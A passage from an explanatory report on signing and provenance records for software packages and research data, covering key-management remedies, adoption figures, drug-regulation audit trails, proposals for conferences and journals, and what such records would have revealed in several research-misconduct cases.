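Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. The thieves who stole Microsoft's key could use it even though it was seven years old. The attacker who compromised TanStack had to take over a release run and publish before the token expired, but still published 84 releases in six minutes.

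Sigstore's main attraction for a laboratory is that departing students have no keys to return. Once the university closes their accounts, they can no longer sign. A post by the person who wrote Python's plan to drop PGP, excerpted in PyCoder's Weekly, argues that Sigstore moves the work of protecting long-lived keys from volunteers to professional teams. The disadvantage, LWN notes, is that everyone then relies on a handful of providers. Readers in 2056 would also need Sigstore's public keys from 2026, so the laboratory should deposit a copy of them with its data.

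Short-lived keys help only if the old credentials are gone. According to Datadog Security Labs, Axios had set up publishing with short-lived credentials for its main version by March 2026, but still had a long-lived npm token for an older version. VentureBeat reports that the versions attackers published had no provenance and that npm had no rule to reject versions without it.

Storing a signing key in hardware prevents attackers from copying it, but malware on the connected computer can still misuse it. Once staff disconnect an infected server, the attacker can sign nothing more, so the laboratory knows when the doubtful signatures end. The instrument's key also belongs in hardware, even though researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on some processors.

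In threshold signing, several people or machines each hold part of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. The small RSA example from the start of this report shows how. The private key was 7, the digest 4 and the signature 16. Suppose the head of the laboratory holds 3 and the university's data office holds 4, which add up to 7:

- The head raises the digest, 4, to the 3rd power. The result is 64, and the remainder after dividing by 33 is 31.
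- The data office raises 4 to the 4th power. The result is 256, and the remainder is 25.
- They multiply 31 by 25 to get 775. The remainder is 16, the same signature as before.

Neither holder needs to know that the whole key is 7, and the checker uses the same public key as before. If the head retires, the parts can change from 3 and 4 to 6 and 1. The total is still 7, so the public key stays the same, but the old 3 doesn't add up to 7 with either new part. Real schemes can also let any two of three holders sign, so the laboratory can still sign if it loses one part.

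Threshold signing would stop an attack like TanStack's only if one of the key holders reviewed each release before approving it. If both parts of the key sit on servers that approve requests automatically, the servers will sign a false file from a trusted workflow.

A checker can instead require statements from several independent parties. Okafor and colleagues designed their system, DiVerify, to protect against three kinds of compromise: a thief takes over the signer's account, the login service issues false identities, or someone tampers with the signing program. The checker can require confirmation from several login services and from a separate component that inspects the signing program. A fresh random number links all the statements to the same signing session, so an attacker can't combine statements from old sessions. The extra evidence adds less than 1.6% to the size of an average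 PyPI package.

The parties must be independent, because two login services give little extra protection if the same email account can reset both passwords. DiVerify also depends on at least one login service being honest and on the inspecting component working correctly. An intact signing program would still sign a poisoned package it received from a trusted build.

| Remedy | What an attacker needs | Would it have stopped the TanStack attack? | Cost to a laboratory |
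|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | A login, or control of a workflow while it runs | No, TanStack already used a short-lived login | Relies on outside services and on keeping their records for decades |
| Hardware storage | Control of the connected computer, or the device itself | No, the attacker used the login inside the running workflow | Devices and replacements for every signer |
| Threshold signing | Enough holders at the same time | Only if a holder checked each release | Holders must be available to sign |
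| Independent attesters | Several separate organisations or systems | Only if one of them rebuilt or inspected the packages | More services to set up and more rules to maintain |

The binding laboratory could store the plate reader's key in hardware, have Ana sign deposits with short-lived keys, and have the head share the layout key with the university's data office. For clean.csv, the layout could require a matching result from a second server run by another department.

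## Who uses these tools and what holds others back

The binding laboratory now has a plate reader that signs its data, two servers that attest to their work, and a data office that holds part of a key. Few real laboratories have any of these. Software developers sign their work far more often, mainly because the registries they publish through made signing nearly automatic. Most published counts of signing cover software.

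### Software packages

Three recent counts differ widely because they measure different things. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu et al., 2026) covers the latest release of every package in four registries. PyPI (2025) counted all the uploads it received over a year. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) samples packages that published at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026.

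| What the count covers | Registry | Share with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release of every package | npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Uploads during 2025 | PyPI | 17% |
| Regularly updated packages, any release | PyPI | 40% |
| Regularly updated packages, any release | npm | 43% |
| Regularly updated packages, any release | crates.io | 13% |

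The first figure is low partly because it includes packages abandoned before attestations existed. The last three are high because they leave out most packages. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of the randomly drawn candidates had published often enough to qualify. The 17% is probably the best guide to what active Python developers do, though it gives more weight to projects that upload often.

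Adoption grew quickly from a low base. When PyPI announced its attestations in November 2024, 20 of its 360 most popular packages had them, according to the forum post *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI's developers had turned them on by default for projects that use its standard publishing tool with trusted publishing, which lets a registered workflow upload packages without a password. More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025.

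Small gaps in such a service can lead projects to keep using the old credentials. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), npm allowed only one trusted-publishing setup per package until September 2026. A project with separate workflows for test and stable versions had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token.

Requiring signatures leads to even higher signing rates. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a PGP signature for every file, and Santos-Grueiro found signing keys for 99% of its sampled packages. The registry also accepts optional Sigstore signatures, but only 0.1% of releases had one.

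### Who checks the signatures

Much less is known about whether anyone checks these records. Many developers install npm packages with pnpm, which since November 2025 has had an optional check that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on.

The check can block legitimate releases. Santos-Grueiro ran it on the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages and 997 recently updated ones, and it blocked 1.6% of the first group and 7.6% of the second. Version 6.3.1 of the package *semver*, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. Of the repositories that use the check, 994 had added an exception for that version.

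The protection is also modest. In a census of compromised npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier releases with evidence, so the check could not have flagged the rest. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding their own evidence. Developers may reasonably decide that this protection doesn't justify the false alarms and leave the setting off, and a journal that checked signed data would face a similar choice.

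Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages and compare the results with the published files. They could verify a much larger share of the packages with provenance, but mostly because careful projects tend to adopt it. When they rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, using it raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points. Results from early adopters may therefore make signing look more useful than it will be for projects that adopt it only because they have to.

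Developers can also sign commits, the saved revisions that make up a program's history. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59%. Some of these signatures come from GitHub, which signs commits that people make on its website. PGP accounts for 98.96% of the signatures, and Sigstore and other certificate-based methods for 0.02%. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the contributors it studied had signed any commits, though people working on security software signed more often. *Claimed or Attested?* leaves the rate for scientific repositories to a later version.

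### Models, journals, instruments and archives

Outside software, there are examples of use but hardly any counts:

- **AI models.** NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalog. There appears to be no published figure for the share of signed models on Hugging Face, where most open models are.
- **Journals.** There is no published count of journals that read Content Credentials.
- **Instruments.** Cytiva's checker is the clearest example, but nobody has published a figure for how many laboratory instruments can sign their data.
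- **Archives.** Depositors can upload a signature as an ordinary file to most archives, but no survey shows how many archives verify one. A white paper from February 2026, which beSpacific's *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, is still urging libraries, archives and museums to begin.
- **Recorded experiments.** K-Veritas has only a few dozen public records.

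Electronic laboratory notebooks are more common. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Integrity and Reproducibility are Two Aspects of the Same Underlying Issue* (2022), drug companies, and increasingly universities, use them to create a trail linking experiments to data, analyses and the people responsible. This trail can be useful without cryptographic signatures, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the notebook system.

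The shared services that support research integrity work without signed data. Invest in Open Infrastructure (2026), which studies how open research tools are funded, describes these services in *The infrastructure of integrity*, a chapter of its annual report. ORCID identifies researchers, ROR identifies institutions, repositories such as Dryad hold data, and Crossref's records let people check whether a cited paper exists. None of the four stages in the chapter includes a digital signature on the data, so a fabricated data file could pass through all of them with a real author, a real university and a valid DOI.

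### Why laboratories have not followed

Jones drew on interviews and published work and found that the main obstacles to authenticating research images were standards, governance and community support. The system also has to be available to and accepted by everyone. Makers of gel imagers and journals each have a good reason to wait for the other, because a maker gains little from adding signatures that no journal checks, and a journal gains little from buying software to check signatures that almost no imager makes. The web solved a similar problem because a few browser makers could change what millions of people saw, but scientific publishing has thousands of journals and no company in that position.

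#### Fitting the tools into existing work

People who already sign software still complain about the tools. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, interviewed 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. Sigstore had made keys easier to manage, but difficulty integrating it with other systems, privacy concerns and organisational factors still held back adoption. Plugins and better programming interfaces might solve some of the integration problems. Some parts of Sigstore were also more mature than others.

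The interviews give useful reasons but can't show how common each one is. The first six participants came through one author's contacts among conference organisers who also sat on in-toto's steering committee, and the rest came through recommendations and other contacts. These are some of the people most likely to persevere with a signing tool. A biologist who has never heard of a transparency log would presumably find such a tool harder to use, and a laboratory has fewer ready-made integrations because its data come from instrument software instead of GitHub.

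#### Work for authors

Advocates say that the extra work is small. *Position* (2026) proposes that machine-learning researchers submit the logs of their main experiments, including learning curves, with their papers. Most researchers already keep such logs with free tools, so *Position* compares the burden to filling in a conference checklist. Logs also raise fewer licensing and security problems than code. But the proposal includes no measurements of the time involved, and a log that the author controls is weak evidence against the author.

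Current habits suggest that researchers don't put enough effort into even simple documentation. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites a 2018 survey of 400 AI papers, none of which documented all the details needed to repeat the work. A typical paper gave 20% to 30% of them.

#### Private data, old instruments and cost

Privacy doesn't have to prevent researchers from signing data, because signing requires only a digest. A hospital's lawyers may still object to publishing a digest of patient records.

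Old instruments are a harder problem, because a preference for signed images would disadvantage laboratories that can't afford to replace a working microscope. Certificates can be expensive too, as the SFO Museum found. No study has estimated what a complete system would cost a laboratory.

### What drug regulators require

Drug companies are required to keep records. Since 1997, the US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Annex 11 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice covers computer systems in drug manufacturing.

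If a technician at a drug factory changes a reading from 1840 to 1240, Part 11 says the software should keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who made the change and when, and the new value must not hide the old one. The 2011 version of Annex 11 lets a firm decide from a risk assessment whether its system needs an automatic trail, but the firm must document the reason for any change to relevant data and review its audit trails regularly. European regulators published a much longer draft revision for comment in July 2025.

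When a supervisor approves the result, Part 11 requires an electronic signature that shows the supervisor's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The firm must link the signature to the record so that nobody can easily copy it onto another record. A user name and password are enough on a system whose access the firm controls, so the signature need not be cryptographic. Part 11 mentions digital signatures as an extra measure for systems that the firm does not control.

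An audit trail of this kind is therefore a log that the company keeps on itself, and a reader without access to the company can't check it. Companies have reason to keep it accurately because inspectors can arrive at a factory and ask to see the records, and the FDA can publish a warning letter, stop imports from the factory or refuse to approve its drugs. In 2013 Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to US charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Since 2003 the FDA has used discretion in enforcing some parts of Part 11, including its audit trail clause, but companies must still keep accurate and complete records.

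Inspectors still find serious problems. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing, the FDA objects to shared logins because they make it impossible to tell who changed a record. The guidance also covers firms that test real samples in unofficial "trial" runs before the official one, which lets them see whether a batch will fail and decide what to report, much like a laboratory that fits a curve ten times and keeps one result. In November 2022, inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India found bags of shredded and torn records, and learned that an employee had poured acid on printouts from laboratory balances.

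Compulsory records did not prevent any of this, but they gave inspectors evidence to find. Universities mostly have neither compulsory records nor inspectors. Even the binding laboratory's work would fall outside the FDA's rules at first, because the agency's standards for laboratory studies exclude basic exploratory work on whether a substance might be useful.

Because the rules require regulated laboratories to have audit trails and electronic signatures, makers of plate readers sell versions of their software with these features. They could presumably add cryptographic signatures if enough buyers needed them.

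### Should journals and conferences require signed results?

Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to make records like those from K-Veritas compulsory in three phases. At first the records would be voluntary, and papers with them would get a badge. In the second phase, conferences would expect them, the submission website would verify them automatically, and the review form would note if one was missing. In the last phase, conferences could examine experimental papers without records more closely or reject them before review. Keita and Homan estimate that this would take three to eight years but don't explain how they got that figure.

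They also answer six objections:

| Objection | Their reply | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| It adds work | Authors put one prefix in front of a command, and the report is automatic | They don't report how long it takes in practice |
| Determined cheats will get around it | True, but cheating would take real computation or a tampered operating system instead of a text editor | Changing one line of a genuine program is still fairly easy |
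| Registering the plan in advance already solves this | A plan doesn't tie the reported numbers to a run, and conferences can require both | Runs outside the recording tool stay invisible |
| Companies can't reveal details of their systems | A minimal version would list only final results, times, software versions and random seeds | Without hardware measurements, a fake run is harder to spot |
| It punishes honest researchers | Verified results would give their work more credibility | Honest authors who can't use the tool may look suspicious |
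| A central server would have too much power | An independent non-profit would run the standard, several services would sign, and the result would only advise reviewers | The third phase would let conferences reject papers for lacking a record |

The reply to the last objection conflicts with the plan. Keita and Homan say that a conference could still accept a paper without a record, but a conference that rejected such papers before review could not. Their point about companies also has a downside, since the firms that would gain most from a flattering benchmark score could submit the weakest evidence.

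#### Optional checks in the past

Several conferences already run artifact evaluation, a voluntary system in which volunteers test the code and data behind a paper, usually after it has been accepted. Keita and Homan summarise a 2023 study in which Daniel Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences over a decade. About 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and the materials worked for 44% of those, or roughly 18% of all the papers. Introducing evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to whether authors shared materials or whether the materials worked.

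This result is discouraging for any scheme that relies on badges. A panel of systems researchers also agreed in 2023 that artifact evaluation should focus on making materials available and reusable rather than on matching exact numbers. Evidence from the package registries is consistent with that from the security conferences. Signing became common where it was compulsory or happened by default, and stayed rare where it took authors separate effort for little reward.

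#### Current duties

No major journal or research funder appears to require cryptographic signatures on research data. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required applicants to plan how they will manage and share their data, but a plan can meet that requirement without mentioning cryptographic hashes. Invest in Open Infrastructure recommends that funders require identifiers for researchers, institutions and datasets. These identifiers would make false affiliations easier to detect and give signatures a reliable identity to refer to.

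The executive order that launched the US government's Genesis Mission in November 2025 directs the Department of Energy to build a platform for training and running AI on scientific data. It lists provenance tracking among the tasks in preparing the first datasets and models, but doesn't define the term or specify digital signatures. The department could meet this requirement with unsigned descriptions such as PROV records. Since the platform will combine data from government, universities and companies, it would be a natural place to require signed records.

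### Who pays for the shared parts

A laboratory can buy its own signing device, but certificate authorities, instrument registers, time-stamping services and transparency logs serve everyone, and some have to run for decades. Invest in Open Infrastructure's figures show how funders treat comparable services. It traced $663 million in grants connected to 94 open research tools between 2001 and 2026:

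| Purpose of the grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research that depends on the tools | $411 million |
| The tools themselves | $192 million |
| Helping others to adopt them | $23 million |
| Unclear | $37 million |

Of the $192 million, $105 million paid for new development and only $64 million for keeping the tools running. These figures may overstate support, because the organisation counted any grant that reached a tool's host as support for the tool, a rule it is now reviewing. But the data also exclude funding other than grants and miss some funders outside the United States.

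Of the 34 tools with more than one direct grant, 22 got all of those grants from a single country, although researchers elsewhere also use the tools. Current budget pressures could affect $42.1 million in active US federal grants, including $3.3 million for Dataverse and $2.3 million for Zenodo. In a related survey of 41 scientific data resources, 39% relied entirely on grants. New US federal awards to those resources fell from 81 in 2024 to 43 in 2025, though some of the drop may be due to grants not yet recorded in public databases.

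*Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (2026) reports that nearly 200 research data repositories have shut down permanently in the last 25 years, more than half of them since 2018.

Invest in Open Infrastructure wants funders to treat maintenance as a regular budget line. A signing service for science would need this more than most, because after the first few years it would have nothing new to show in a grant application. Sigstore has avoided the problem so far because software companies need it for their own products. Laboratories can use it for free.

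## What the records can and cannot say about whether data are true

A laboratory could use every tool described so far and still publish false data, with instruments that sign their readings, servers that record each step, an archive that holds timestamped copies, and readers who can rebuild the software and re-run the analysis. Whether a reader would notice depends on where the falsehood entered.

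The table lists seven ways data can go wrong and shows whether each kind of record would reveal the problem to a reader who checks the record. "Recorded steps" covers both in-toto links and run records like those of K-Veritas.

| What goes wrong | Instrument signature | Recorded steps | Archive copy with timestamp | Attested hardware | Rebuilding and re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file after capture | Yes: the digest no longer matches | Yes: one step's output differs from the next step's input | Only if the file reached the archive first | Partly: the report gives the input's digest, to compare with the original's | No: the altered file gives the same altered result |
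| Someone edits a number in the paper | No: it covers only the raw file | Yes: the recorded output differs from the paper | Yes, if the archive holds the results file | Yes: the signed output differs from the paper | Yes: the re-run gives the real number |
| Someone picks the best of many runs | Only if the instrument numbers its files, so that gaps show | Only if nobody can work outside the recorder | No: the other runs never reach the archive | Only if the data's owner counts the runs | No: the chosen run repeats perfectly |
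| Simulated input reaches the signer | No: the instrument signs it like any other | No: the links start from a false file | No: the archive's staff were not in the laboratory | No: the right program ran on false input | No: the same input gives the same result |
| A sound instrument measures the wrong sample | No: the reading is genuine | Only if someone scanned the sample's label and the label is right | No: the file is the one the laboratory sent | No: the hardware has no contact with the sample | No: the mix-up left no trace in the file |
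| The analysis is faulty | No, but the readings survive for a new analysis | Partly: they identify the script to inspect | Partly: others can read a deposited script | No: the report proves that the faulty script ran | Only if the checker writes a new analysis |
| An insider uses a valid key | Only if the key can't leave the instrument and nobody feeds it false input | Only if other people hold the keys for other steps | Partly: a timestamp exposes a backdated file | Only if the machine is out of the insider's reach | Yes for a forged result, no for forged readings |

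The records work best against edited numbers, because a reader can compare the paper with the record. They work worst against simulated input, as when a Nikon camera signed a picture from its memory card. They miss selection whenever the author can work unrecorded, for example by trying ten fits without K-Veritas and then recording the best one. An outsider who takes over a trusted system can do what an insider can, which is why the false TanStack packages carried valid provenance.

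### Altered spreadsheets

Data Colada, a blog by three behavioral scientists, has published the most detailed account of a spreadsheet that someone changed. The data come from the first study in a 2012 paper on dishonesty, in which 101 people solved puzzles for $1 each and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Some signed an honesty pledge at the top of the form, some at the bottom, and a control group did not sign. The paper reported that 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their score, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom.

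Data Colada's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) examined a spreadsheet that was sorted by group and then by participant number, except for eight rows that were duplicated or out of order. Those eight rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction. To find out what had happened to them, it used calcChain, a hidden list in each Excel file of the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If someone moves a row, its formulas keep their old place in the list.

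Row 70, for example, listed participant 7 in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, the row's formula came between those of rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 of the control group. Because 7 falls between 3 and 10, Data Colada concluded that someone had moved the row by hand from one group to another.

CalcChain was an accidental provenance record. It had no signature, and saving the spreadsheet as a CSV file would have erased it. A deliberate record would have been simpler to use. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from court documents. A research assistant emailed the data to Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, on Friday 16 July 2010. By Sunday afternoon Gino had sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many changed values. If the assistant had deposited the file in an archive that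 Friday, comparing the two versions would have exposed the changes in minutes.

The altered version would also have passed some checks. It has been in a public repository since 2020, and a signed receipt from that repository would have shown the correct digest and deposit date for a file that someone had changed ten years earlier.

Gino denies any misconduct. She sued Harvard, her later employer, in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims but stressed that the ruling did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, 2026).

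Part of the dispute concerns the date of one file. In 2023 Gino said she had found a spreadsheet showing that Harvard had investigated the wrong dataset. Harvard says she fabricated it. The computer's file catalog listed the spreadsheet's last change as 17 July 2010, but the date stored inside the file was 23 September 2023. Copying a file can make the catalog date newer than the internal one, but not older, so Harvard's forensic expert concluded that someone had set the catalog date back. Gino swore that neither she nor anyone acting for her had created a backdated file. Anyone with access to a computer can change such dates, but a trusted timestamp from 2010 would have shown that the file existed then.

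### Data that outsiders could not see

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates among about 96,000 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. The data came from Surgisphere, a small US company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. The World Health Organization paused its trials of the drug because of the findings, according to the NHS's *Authors retract Lancet study indicating hydroxychloroquine was linked with higher death rates*.

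After other researchers questioned the data, Desai's three co-authors arranged an independent review. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers its full dataset, client contracts or full audit report, saying this would break client agreements and confidentiality rules. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel wrote in their retraction notice that the reviewers therefore could not do their job. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second paper based on Surgisphere data at the same time, two days after both journals published expressions of concern, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*.

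Signed statements from the hospitals would have settled much earlier whether Surgisphere's data came from them. Each hospital could have signed the digest of the file it sent, and reviewers could have asked for those signatures without seeing any patient's record. A company with no hospital data could not have produced them unless it also invented hospitals, which the certificates should prevent. Without the hospitals' signatures, most of the other tools would not have stopped the study. Surgisphere could have timestamped its database, run the published analysis on attested hardware and given readers a valid attestation report without showing that any patient existed.

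The paper on AI and materials discovery raises the same problem with a company's data. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a preprint about an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams using the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents, The Decoder reported. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. An outside computer scientist's concerns then led to an internal review, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*.

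In *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025), MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It withheld its reasons because of student privacy laws, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. The two most likely cases are that the data were invented or that they were altered. In both cases, the useful record would have been a statement from the company that it had supplied a file with a particular digest. A company that wanted to stay anonymous could have sent the statement to the journal's editor in confidence. Records made by the author alone, such as a signature, a timestamp or a chain of links between scripts, would have been valid in both cases.

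The case also shows a gap in signatures. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn because only authors could request a withdrawal and this author had not. If he had signed the data in 2024, MIT's announcement would not have invalidated the signature, because the digest would not have changed. Revocation withdraws a key's certificate but does not retract the data, so software that checks signatures also needs to check for retractions.

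Data that anyone can download may get no more scrutiny. Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity at Queensland University of Technology, found that 135 published papers had used three doubtful datasets from the data-sharing site Kaggle, according to Kovac's *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (2026). If Kaggle had signed all three, each research team would have known only that it had the same file as the others.

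### Doubtful documents and changed code

Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) reported that Italian firms whose managers trained in the United States in the 1950s performed better for at least fifteen years. The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026. Its editor had lost confidence in the findings and cited potentially manipulated images, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that a font expert had found modern type in images of documents supposedly from the mid-20th century.

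Scans signed by the archives that hold the original documents would have given the journal something to compare with the images. A signing camera in the researcher's office would not have done so, because it would sign a photograph of a modern imitation just as it would one of a 1950s letter. Monasterio (2026), an economist who had praised the paper, argues in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli* that the data and code could have been public, reproducible and open to audit without raising suspicion. He credits the paper's exposure to Davide Cantoni, who knew the archives well enough to doubt it.

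The same journal retracted a paper on French dividend taxes in 2023. Retraction Watch's *Econ study retracted after researchers find ‘undocumented alterations in the code’* (2023) reported that critics blamed the alterations for the main findings, while one author stood by the results. According to the retraction notice, the authors had made changes between conditional acceptance and publication without telling the editors. If the journal had kept a digest of the code at acceptance, its software would have flagged the change before publication. An editor would still have had to determine whether it was a correction or a manipulation. Times Higher Education's *Author contests own retraction note after ‘unintentional errors’* (2023) reported that the author who contested the notice called the errors unintentional and said a different method had given the same results.

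An analysis can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Michael Wiebe re-examined a 2021 paper which found that inventors produce more patents when they work in larger technology clusters. He found that one part used the wrong model and another had a coding error, and that the results were null once both were fixed, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026). Signed links, attested hardware and an exact re-run would all have confirmed the original numbers, because the faulty code did produce them.

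### How suspicious an unsigned dataset is

The Office of Research Integrity advises researchers to treat data without credentials with suspicion. How suspicious they should be depends on how many honest researchers sign. Suppose that 2% of datasets are fabricated and, optimistically, that no fabricator can get a signature. Out of 1,000 datasets, 20 are then fabricated and 980 are honest:

| | 5% of honest datasets signed | 90% of honest datasets signed |
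|---|---|---|
| Honest and signed | 49 | 882 |
| Honest and unsigned | 931 | 98 |
| Fabricated, all unsigned | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that an unsigned dataset is fabricated | 20 of 951, or 2.1% | 20 of 118, or 17% |

If 5% of honest researchers sign their data, the chance that an unsigned dataset is fabricated is 2.1%, compared with 2% for all datasets. Signing is probably rarer than 5% for laboratory data today, so the advice is premature. If 90% sign, a missing signature justifies a closer look, but 98 of the 118 unsigned datasets (83%) are honest. An unsigned dataset would be more likely fabricated than honest only if more than about 98% of honest researchers signed.

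The average of 17% can also mislead. Suppose the 98 honest unsigned datasets all come from laboratories whose instruments can't sign, and fabrication is equally common everywhere. Those laboratories produce 100 datasets, of which two are fabricated, so the chance that any one of them is fabricated is still 2%. The other 900 come from laboratories that could have signed. All 882 honest ones carry signatures, so the 18 without are all fabricated. An editor should therefore ask whether the laboratory had a signing instrument before treating a missing signature as evidence of fabrication, because otherwise the suspicion falls mostly on laboratories with old equipment.

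The assumption that fabricators can't get signatures is also too generous, because a dishonest researcher can fill a plate with dye and get a signed reading. If half of the 20 fabricators got signatures this way and 90% of honest researchers signed, the chance that an unsigned dataset was fabricated would fall from 17% to 9%. About 1% of signed datasets would be fabricated, compared with none under the original assumption. Journals that reject unsigned data would give fabricators more reason to try this, so signatures would probably become less informative as the requirement spread.

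### Proofs can be checked from the file

Mathematics doesn't have this problem when a computer can check the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step against fixed rules. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

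Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude to check the proof. The checks would have given the same result if an anonymous stranger had posted the file. A signature would establish who deserves credit, but it would not affect whether the proof is valid. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement at the end means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is a tiny part of the file and anyone can read it.

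The evidence for a measurement is outside the file. Suppose a plate reader writes plate.csv after an honest run, and a forger elsewhere types the same 96 numbers in the same format. The two files are identical and have the same digest, 9f3c. Any program that reads only the file must give the same result for both, although only the first describes a protein. A signature shows that a certain instrument produced the file, which the numbers alone can't show.

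Part of the binding result can be checked as a proof can. Anyone can fit the curve to clean.csv and confirm that it gives K = 42 nM, whoever did the original fit, but they cannot tell from the file whether the wells held the right protein. Better software can therefore remove the need to trust the calculation, but not the need to trust the measurement.

### The case for keeping records anyway

Many frauds are easy because changing a file takes minutes and leaves little evidence. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) describes another paper that Harvard investigated, which used an online survey of 599 people. Investigators compared the posted file with the responses on the survey company's server and found 168 altered rows. If the survey company had signed its export and the journal had checked it, editing a spreadsheet would not have been enough. A cheat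 would have had to submit false answers while the survey was open. An AI agent could do that, so this adds less work than it once did, but the answers would have to arrive before anyone knew the result.

In a system where hospitals sign their data, faking a hospital database would take accomplices at the hospitals, so more people would know about the fraud and could report it.

Records could also shorten investigations. Data Colada reported its concerns to Harvard in 2021, the university's report ran to 1,288 pages, and the parties were still in court five years later. The original survey file had no participant numbers, so investigators had to match people by the short essays they had written to compare the two versions. The forensic expert examined two copies of a laptop, a system log and a cloud account to date the disputed spreadsheet. Timestamps would have established which files existed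 on which dates, but not who made a change or whether it was deliberate.

Signed records would also help honest researchers, whom weak records might wrongly implicate. Gino has suggested that someone with access to her survey account may have changed the data there after publication. Simmons considers this very implausible, but a signed export from the day the survey closed would have tested it directly. Data Colada acknowledged in its 2023 post that the original survey files would have cleared Gino just as conclusively if the accusations were wrong. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán, Gino also says that the finding about this survey paper relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed.

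Junior staff may have the most to gain from timestamped data deposits. Gino had suggested that a research assistant might have made an honest error while cleaning the survey data. In the tax-form study, the assistant happened to resend the original numbers nine days after the altered results had gone out, and Harvard's expert cited this as a reason to think the assistant had not changed them. A deposit made on the day the work ended would provide such evidence every time, so an assistant's protection would not depend on a chance email.

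A difference between two versions doesn't prove fraud, however. Data Colada's *Data Falsificada #5* (2026) compared a research assistant's file with the published data from a 2011 paper by Gino and two co-authors about teams that folded T-shirts. The counts differed for 29 of 159 participants, though the assistant had warned that later corrections might explain some differences. A digest wouldn't distinguish a corrected typing error from an invented count, so the bloggers argued from the pattern of differences. Honest corrections should go in both directions, whereas tampering should mostly favor the hypothesis. Laboratories could make such disputes easier to settle by recording a reason for every correction, as drug companies do.

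### Checks that reach the sample

To find out whether 42 nM is true, someone has to go back to the drug and the protein.

The cheapest way to prepare for doubts about the data is to keep samples. The laboratory could freeze some protein from each batch, label each tube with the digest of the matching plate file, and leave half the tubes with the university's data office. An investigator could later thaw a tube and identify the protein, which would reveal the student's mistake when no signature could. This works only if the tubes survive and the labels are right, but a cheat would need to tamper with tubes in two freezers.

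Paper records can serve the same purpose. In the tax-form study, each form had a signature line at the top, one at the bottom, or none. If the researchers had kept the forms and each had a participant number, participant 7's form would have shown which group that person was in. For the Italian study, the original documents in the archives are the equivalent.

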